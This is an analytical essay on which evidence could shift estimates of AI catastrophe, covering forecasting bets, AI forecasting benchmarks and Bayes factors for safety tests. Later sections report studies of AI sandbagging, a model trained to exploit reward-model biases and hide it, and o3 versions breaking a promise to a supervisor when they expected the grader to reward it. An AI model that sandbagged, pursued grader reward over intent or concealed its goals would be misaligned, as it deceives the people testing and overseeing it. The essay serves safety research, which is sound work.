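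Suppose an optimist who puts the risk at 5% gives some event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2028, and says its occurrence would raise the estimate to 15%. These numbers imply that the estimate must fall to 2.5% if the date passes without the event, and that the optimist must think the event 3.4 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. If a pessimist had given the event a 40% chance, its occurrence would also favour the pessimist as a forecaster by a factor of 2. That factor measures only who predicted the event better, so it can be large even for an event unrelated to catastrophe.

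### A bet between two pessimists

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find a near-term event on which their predictions differed. Both are pessimists, but Christiano expects AI to improve gradually, while Yudkowsky is more inclined to expect sudden jumps. Yudkowsky named three events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, and the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends.

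Christiano did not expect many programmers ever to earn that much, or anyone to spend that much on a model until people had already faced the danger from misaligned AI. He did offer to bet on growth, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win early only if the end of the world looked too close for four such years, so Christiano would have to pay him just before the end. They also looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that events would settle early enough.

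Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. In this contest, the best school-age mathematicians attempt six problems. Christiano at first gave an AI less than a 4% chance of winning gold by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, twice the figure on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Christiano then looked through ten past contests and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. He thought a very impressive program might have had a chance in six of the ten years, and raised his estimate. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) lists the final figures as under 8% for Christiano and over 16% for Yudkowsky. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025.

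Yudkowsky and Christiano had to work out the terms. An existing challenge required developers to open-source their AI before the contest began. Yudkowsky would not predict whether a company would do that, and Christiano did not care, so they dropped the condition. Readers objected to the rule for picking the hardest problem, because some problems that most people fail to solve have a one-line computer proof. Christiano accepted that both of his measures were noisy. He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit for a win than he could earn with a 16% forecast, and asked him to state a higher figure beforehand, which would count against him more if no AI won. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

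In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One reader of Christiano's post doubted that OpenAI's announcement yet met the standards of the bet, while another thought it clearly showed the technical ability that Yudkowsky had forecast. According to a later comment, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Both companies' systems solved five problems and missed the sixth, so Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held up, though Yudkowsky had given no figure for that problem.

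### What the gold medal was worth

Yudkowsky gave the medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favours Yudkowsky as a forecaster by a factor of 2. If no AI had won, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of 92 ÷ 84, or about 1.1. It would have taken nearly eight such outcomes to favour Christiano as strongly as one medal favours Yudkowsky.

By the simplest rule, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One reader thought this far too much for a question that neither man had studied closely, and suggested a factor of 1.05. Christiano agreed that a small update was reasonable. He also believed that most people working in deep learning, the method behind modern AI, would have given the medal a higher chance than Yudkowsky did. If so, the result is hardly evidence for the views that set Yudkowsky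 apart from them.

Christiano had also said that a medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. These figures imply that he thought a medal was twice as probable if transformative AI was coming by 2040 as if it was not, and 2.3 times as probable if takeoff would be hard as if it would not. Without a medal, the two probabilities should have fallen to about 24% and 28%. A medal won without solving the hardest problems would move him somewhat less. He also thought the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving and there was no trend to extrapolate.

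Both numbers concern the speed of progress, and their effect on an estimate of catastrophe depends on how much a hard takeoff would change the risk. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 60% after a hard takeoff and 45% otherwise. Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% would then raise their total risk from 49.5% to 52.5%. An optimist who puts the risk at 0.1% either way would not change their estimate. The bet had a date, a checkable result and two probabilities, which most public exchanges on AI lack, but the two men never said how a medal would affect their estimates of the risk.

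### Forecasting elections

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. They think chance limits how well anyone can do at either, and that people are already close to the limit. They later contrasted forecasting with chess, where sheer computation gives a machine a decisive advantage.

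The predictions matter to their case for safety. They argue that if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI, it becomes much easier to control, especially if superhuman persuasion is not a concern. But the essay gives no deadline or probabilities for the predictions. It also leaves open how much allowance to make for known human faults, such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion.

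At the time, AI was well behind the best forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best forecasting bots, and in the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by 20 points per question. Their lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Chance could easily explain a lead that small, though four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

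Other comparisons also show AI and human forecasters roughly level. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often concern one-off events. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone, although teams consistently do better than individuals, and that they seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is relevant because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was particularly about teams.

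Bots have also begun to win open competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot came third. Forecasters on the site gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest, and one won it (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). At least one forecaster has publicly changed his mind. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but in the summer of 2026 he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they were now close. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but his new view fits the other results.

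So far AI has caught up with trained people without clearly passing them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still stands. A web search found no reply from either of them to the 2026 results.

In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) made a bolder forecast in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction they took to cover at least a decade. They gave a 60% chance that by the end of November 2026 AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people at geopolitical forecasting. The deadline has passed and the answer is arguable. The best bot outscored six of the ten Metaculus professionals, which could count as "most", but Ren and Khoja listed beating superforecasters among the conditions that would settle the question, and on ForecastBench AI has only matched them. The two predictions could also both be right, since AI might beat most trained individuals and still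 not beat a good team.

### How much the forecasting test can decide

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about AI forecasting a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and stops, he thinks there may be something special about that level, and that Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research. If AI goes far beyond that level, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. Writing in July 2026, he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

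Reeves also expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things, but he denies that forecasting is a good test. *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (Reeves, 2026) compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game at which AI will never beat people because it involves no skill. Reeves and some colleagues once compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on football games, baseball games and film revenues, and the markets did only slightly better. He concludes that most events people want to predict are about as chaotic as next month's weather, so even a very capable AI would predict them only a little better.

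Alexander's answer in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. On the sports questions, prediction markets scored 0.04 better than a guess of 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professionals score 0.13 better than the base rate. This shows that skill matters about three times as much in geopolitics as in sport, but the dispute is over how much uncertainty the professionals have left for a better forecaster to remove, which these scores don't measure.

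Alexander and Reeves agree that superintelligence is possible but disagree about how likely AI is to level off near the best human teams. For illustration, Narayanan and Kapoor might give a 90% probability to this happening by mid-2028, Reeves 80% and Alexander 30%. Levelling off would then favour Narayanan and Kapoor over Alexander by a factor of 3, but over Reeves by a factor of only 1.1. If AI instead went far past human teams, the result would favour Alexander over Narayanan and Kapoor by a factor of 7, and Reeves over them by a factor of 2.

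Someone can accept that AI forecasts well and still reject its forecasts about AI. Alexander asked two AI forecasting services about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He decided that the services were probably not good at this kind of question, and noted that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting AI. He may be right, but he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview. By November, Alexander (2026) was listing conditional questions in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as one kind on which people still need to learn how well AI performs.

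### Persuading people against their own interest

Reeves tentatively accepts the prediction about persuasion as a meaningful test. In July 2026 two leading AI models told him that AI was already superhuman at persuasion, and he did not believe them.

The prediction is hard to test properly. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in existing experiments have too little at stake. One experiment asked participants whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI, which put nothing at stake, or let them donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any persuasion. A fair test would have AI and trained people compete to talk others into something seriously harmful, and no ethics committee is likely to allow that. The users whom chatbots drew into delusion did act against their own interests, but nobody knows whether a skilled human manipulator with as many hours of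 their attention would have done less damage.

### Findings that would surprise Narayanan

Narayanan has said more about this in conversation than in print. In April 2025 he discussed the speed of AI's effects in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, who thinks dangerous AI could arrive within a few years and with little warning. She asked how he would react if, in 2025 or 2026, a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, sent emails, booked flights and was good enough that he would want to use it. He answered that this "would definitely be a big shift" and would significantly change his evaluation. He had counted about half a dozen barriers to such assistants, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an AI. If all of them were overcome within two years, he would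 want to understand why.

The statement has a date, which is about to pass, but no probability. Its main condition also depends on Narayanan's own opinion of the product. He and his colleagues still held in November 2026 that people and organisations would set the pace of AI's effects, so if he thinks such an assistant exists, its existence has not changed that conclusion. If no such assistant exists, that would not count against his opponents, because the *AI 2027* team has said it would not be very surprised if AI still failed at booking flights in 2029.

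He named several other findings in the same conversation:

- An agent reliable enough to do the shopping or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, would be "super convincing", because he does not expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- If skills that AI learned in games or simulations carried over to open-ended work, that would count against his view that AI has to learn from slow experience in real organisations.
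- If AI companies were letting their own systems lead teams, handle procurement and move significant sums of money, he would substantially change his views on much of what he and Cotra had discussed.
- If better AI shifted the balance in cybersecurity towards attackers, he would accept that some level of capability might be too dangerous to develop without new precautions.

The last is the closest to a statement about catastrophe. It also needs a measure he thought was missing, and he wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like one that the US defence research agency DARPA ran about a decade ago and, as far as he knew, never repeated. The third finding would require outsiders to see how AI companies work. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is progressing gives a partial view, but it covers the speed of research, not how much authority the company has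 handed to AI.

Narayanan leaves out numbers because he thinks forecasters get clear answers by asking very narrow questions. He would rather compare whole worldviews against many indicators, with people judging the fit. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity", which depends on exam answers in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave AI a 95% chance of reaching parity by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the answer will reveal almost nothing about whether AI can replace professionals. Their criticism of the question is fair, but judging the fit afterwards lets each side decide that its own worldview did well.

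### Where the two groups' predictions part

In November 2025, *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* published a joint statement in Asterisk that shows why the two camps found it so hard to set each other a test. Both expect AI to behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. This means AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, both camps expect industries to hand tasks over to AI slowly and workers to move to other tasks. When AI automates part of AI research, they expect the remaining parts to limit progress, so that research speeds up but not dramatically.

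They also agree about current dangers. They write that nobody has solved alignment and that AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that tests do not detect. They say people should treat every system as possibly misaligned and should not give today's AI autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Catching another model deceiving its testers would therefore not support one group's view over the other's.

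The two camps' predictions first diverge on what happens once AI fully automates AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically, while Narayanan and Kapoor think a lack of real-world data and other outside limits could hold it back. The camps also disagree about when AI will stop making mistakes like booking a flight to the wrong city. *AI 2027* predicts this will plausibly happen within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer.

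The statement contains one clear concession, from Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. *AI 2027* rated this more likely than not. Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure, but if we guess 5% for them and assume 55% for *AI 2027*, strong AGI arriving by late 2035 would favour *AI 2027* by a factor of 11, and its absence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor by a factor of about 2.

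The two sides might still disagree about whether anyone had built strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor regard it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, and they do not think anyone can build it in a laboratory. In their guide to the normal-technology view, they say that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards. If a company announced strong AGI in 2030, they could reply that the system had never operated in the real world. They do expect that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

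One of the shared predictions already looks doubtful. Both groups expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but de Neufville notes that by August 2026 language models could already solve important open problems in mathematics. The groups may not have counted mathematics as science. Even if they did, the failed prediction would not favor either group, because both made it.

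The groups said they were working on measurements that would show early which future was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor also credit the Golden Gate Institute for AI with efforts to identify cruxes and agree on indicators. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. They describe this capability as necessary but not always sufficient for large effects, and say that reaching it would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If AI passed the threshold in law, for example, and law firms still changed slowly, Narayanan and Kapoor would have better evidence for those claims than they have now.

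### Findings named in advance

The table lists the main public commitments and what had become of them by early December 2026.

| Who | Finding | Probability stated | Has it happened? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 | Under 8% | Yes, in July 2025 | Confirmed the result; had said beforehand that he would expect powerful AI sooner |
| Yudkowsky | The same | Over 16% | Yes | Had named no change to his own views |
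| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI meaningfully outperforms trained people at geopolitical forecasting | None; they predict it will not | Not clearly; roughly level | A web search found no reply to the 2026 results |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI does the same at persuading people against their own interest | None; they predict it will not | No agreed test | Restated their general position in November 2026 |
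| Narayanan | A general assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | None | Depends on his own judgement | Restated his general position in November 2026 |
| Ren and Khoja | AI outperforms most trained people at geopolitical forecasting by the end of November 2026 | 60% | Arguable | Had named no change to their own views |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Strong AGI within a decade of November 2025 | None | Not yet due | Accept that it would defeat their view |
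| *AI 2027* authors | The same | More than 50% | Not yet due | Moved their dates much earlier in November 2026 |

None of these statements includes an estimate of how far the finding would change anyone's probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such probabilities as too unreliable to guide policy, so they could hardly give one. But people who refuse to give a probability can still say what they would do. Cotra asked Narayanan to suppose that a controlled trial had shown AI guiding randomly chosen high school students through making smallpox. He said he would rather restrict the materials and check buyers' identities than stop AI development, and he hoped that earlier tests would have given some warning. But if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers, he could see "some version of a pause being warranted". A pause would not keep it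 from them if freely available models were as good as the best private ones. His answer concerns people who misuse AI, and he and Cotra did not agree on an equivalent trial for AI that escapes human control.

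## Whether experiments can establish what each hypothesis predicts

Optimists and pessimists would find it easier to agree on what a test result shows if they knew how often a dangerous AI would fail the test and how often a safe one would. Medical laboratories estimate such rates for their tests by using patients whose condition they already know. AI researchers can do something similar by deliberately training a flaw into some models, leaving others sound, and counting how often a test tells them apart. They call the flawed models "model organisms", after the mice and flies that biologists use to study disease.

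### Hit rates and false alarms

A test's hit rate is the share of flawed models it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound models it flags. These are the two likelihoods of a positive result, so the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is the Bayes factor. If a test flags 70% of models with planted flaws and 10% of sound models, a positive result has a Bayes factor of 7. It misses 30% of the flawed models and clears 90% of the sound ones, so a negative result has a Bayes factor of 30 ÷ 90, or one third.

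Someone who thought a model 25% likely to be flawed would move to 70% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. Someone who began at 1% would move to 6.6% or 0.3%. Both would be using the same likelihoods, but these apply only to the hypothesis that one model has one kind of flaw, which is much narrower than the hypothesis that a catastrophe is coming.

Researchers need to test many models to estimate these rates precisely. Suppose a test flags seven of ten flawed models and one of ten sound ones. The 95% confidence interval is then 35% to 93% for the hit rate and 0.3% to 45% for the false-alarm rate. Depending on the true rates within those ranges, the Bayes factor of a positive result could be in the hundreds or slightly below 1.

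### Two audits with planted flaws

In 2025 Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues 2025). Developers often train chatbots to please a reward model, a second AI that stands in for human judges and has its own biases. Anthropic had trained this model to exploit the reward model's biases and to hide that it was doing so. The company later used methods from the exercise to audit its products, and Sheshadri and colleagues released a replica of the model for others to practise on.

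All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the exercise could not measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none. Without that false-alarm rate, the exercise could not provide a Bayes factor even if every team had succeeded.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by underperforming on a test, and it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team built five models, two that sandbagged and three that did not, and gave some of them odd behaviours to confuse investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models sandbagged, and then another 80 in which it could also train them.

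| | Sandbaggers caught | Sound models wrongly flagged | Bayes factor of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the investigators could train the models | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 |
| After they could | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |

Taken literally, these factors mean that a flag is slight evidence that a model is sound. At the end of the first phase, the investigators recommended deploying only one of the five models, and it was a sandbagger. But Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate detection rates from so few models and a single team of investigators. The result also depended on the threshold for a flag. In the second phase, the investigators gave one sound model and one sandbagger each a 49% probability of sandbagging. With a threshold of 45%, they would have flagged all five models, and the factor would have been exactly 1.

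Later analysis suggested that with more time the investigators would probably have caught the second sandbagger and cleared another sound model. That would have raised the factor to 3, though hindsight makes it easier to see what would have worked. In a practice round with simpler models, reading the models' answers had mostly been enough, though one sandbagger still escaped. A test's hit rate therefore depends on the kind of flaw, and it can fall when someone makes the flaw harder to find.

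The investigators' best technique was to train a model on one correct answer to a test question. This restored a sandbagger's full performance on that test, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not show that a model had been hiding anything. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could use the technique on every model and ignore this problem, but the problem matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether AI systems deceive their testers.

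### What training teaches a model to pursue

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about which motives ordinary training produces. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure one such motive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the paper calls reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both motives produce the same behaviour, which is another case of the identification problem.

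Højmark and colleagues separated them by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a certain style of computer code while users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. They then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

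grader gap = how often the model uses a style when the grader is supposed to like it and users are not − how often it uses that style when the preferences are reversed

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with an imaginary European law as a control.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model: one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An earlier version of the method, which taught a model only one party's preference, could not tell these copies apart. For example, the copy trained to please OpenAI's leadership would read that European law required a style and infer that the leadership wanted it too. When the documents instead gave two parties conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom each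 of the three copies was trained to please, on short programming tasks. The researchers could recognise the earlier version's failure because they already knew whom each copy was trained to please.

Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also describes two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat for reward. The grader gap rose from 33 percentage points before the training to 86 after it in one model, and rose far less in the other, which Redwood had already judged to be the weaker cheater.

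Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not finish the job without it. The documents implied either that the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the job finished.

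| | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and 13% of the time under the other belief. A kept promise is therefore about 7 times as likely under the first belief as under the second. For the early version, it is only about 1.3 times as likely. Someone who saw the late version behave honestly would learn a lot about what it expected the grader to reward, but could not assume it would stay honest if that expectation changed.

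Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models' tendency to side with the grader also grew during the run, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a course project that tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. This makes it less likely that reinforcement learning always produces a reward-seeker, but it does not show that the o3 result was wrong, because the two models were trained differently.

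### Predictions that both camps could test

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that observers cannot tell from a painted barn why an AI painted it. The grader gap in the o3 result shows that researchers can sometimes tell motives apart in today's models by changing what a model believes and watching what it does. But the result also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion that training can produce good behaviour without the motive developers wanted. Barnett and his co-authors could answer that students also write what they think the examiner wants, so reward-seeking fits human-like drives.

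Optimists' expectation that developers will notice and fix faults is easier to test. Højmark and colleagues warn that training a reward-seeker to stop misbehaving may only teach it what graders currently punish. This suggests a test whose result the two camps should predict differently. If fixes change a model's motives, its grader gap should shrink after safety training, including on tasks the training did not cover, but if they change only surface behaviour, the gap should remain. Both camps could state a probability for each outcome before anyone measures the gap.

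A general theory of training could supply many more such tests. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij of Apollo Research and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It offers measurements as "common ground" for testing arguments that people have mostly made in words. It predicts, for example, that for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

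A simple case shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, split evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can earn reward in 100 rounds. With 100 kinds of task, it can earn reward in only 10. Working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 1,000 rounds either way, so more varied training favors that strategy over the narrower tricks.

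An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at the start, if the training is varied enough. The relation is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

Both camps could accept this prediction, in which case its success would barely favour either one (a Bayes factor near 1). They would still have to say how dangerous a very powerful reward-seeker would be. They might also put different numbers into the same equations. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" effects, in which reinforcement learning amplifies the dispositions a model already has. An optimist who thinks that learning from human writing gives models fairly decent motives would then forecast a good result, while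 a pessimist who doubts this would forecast a bad one. Measuring models before reinforcement learning could narrow that disagreement.

*Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest in autumn 2026 that compared theories of this kind by scoring their forecasts. A research group trained models to show more or less of each of 24 traits and measured what happened to the others. Before the group released its results, entrants submitted either numerical forecasts or a written theory for an AI to turn into forecasts. The score measured how well the forecasts ranked the effects. An uninformed guess would score about 0, and the highest possible score was 0.85.

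Under the organiser's intended scoring rule, a theory based on human psychology scored highest, at 0.30, and the lowest of the 16 entries scored 0.19. This mildly supports the expectation that AI traits correlate as human ones do, but it is weak evidence against the rival theories, because they also did better than chance and the leading entries were within measurement error of one another.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

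Pessimists can accept every number from such experiments and still object that the experiments used the wrong models. A test that finds planted flaws may miss unintended ones, and a hit rate measured on present models may not hold for much stronger ones. Optimists can likewise question an alarm, because ordinary sound models may have oddities that the sound models in the experiment lacked.

Planted flaws could be easier or harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. As Taylor and colleagues point out, a model trained directly to sandbag does not have to reason about when to do it, so investigators cannot catch it by reading its reasoning. A model that came to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its reasoning, but it might also adapt when investigators tried to expose it, which the planted sandbaggers did not do.

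The objection changes how much people can learn from repeated tests. Suppose that a test catches 70% of planted flaws and flags 10% of sound models, and let r be the probability that natural flaws are like planted ones. If they are not, suppose that the test flags a flawed model only as often as a sound one. Suppose also that the results are otherwise independent. The Bayes factor of n clean results is then:

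(1 − r) + r × (1/3)^n

Each clean result shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows the probability of a flaw for someone who initially puts it at 25%.

| Clean results | r = 100% | r = 90% | r = 50% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 23.7% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 0.14% | 3.3% | 14.3% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 3.2% | 14.3% | 23.1% |

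Suppose an optimist puts r, the probability that the models used to calibrate the test were representative, at 90%, and a pessimist puts it at 10%. They agree about the test's measured rates and about every result, but after ten clean results the optimist estimates the risk at 3.2% and the pessimist at 23.1%. Another hundred clean results would hardly change either estimate, because they would not settle the disagreement about r.

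Repeated alarms can overcome the pessimist's doubt. With r at 10%, one alarm has a factor of only 1.6, but three independent alarms have a factor of 35, because that many alarms would be evidence that the test works on this flaw. An optimist may worry instead that sound models in real use set off the test as often as flawed ones. If the optimist gives that a 10% probability, no number of alarms can have a combined factor above 10. The UK exercise, in which investigators flagged all three sound models, makes this worry reasonable.

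Researchers can gather evidence about r itself. They could develop a test on several kinds of planted flaw, then try it on a kind its designers had never seen. They could also run it on old models whose flaws were discovered later, such as the version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. This would give a hit rate for natural flaws, but only those somebody eventually noticed. Højmark and colleagues did a partial version of this testing when they checked their method on planted loyalties and then used it on versions of o3 that nobody had trained to be reward-seekers.

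Applying results from present models to future ones is harder. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research made tests of current models its second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how behaviour changes as developers scale up training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) similarly compares AI agents across more than 100 training sequences and observes their behaviour in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. If researchers can use such trends to forecast the next generation's hit rates and grader gaps, they can check the forecasts against each new generation.

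Barnett and his co-authors should expect forecasts like these to keep working, since they expect people to learn from each system. Yudkowsky and Soares could expect them to work for several generations and then fail when an AI first becomes able to defeat its makers. A run of accurate forecasts would raise r for the next ordinary step, but it would raise r for the step to such an AI only for people who already thought that step was like the earlier ones.
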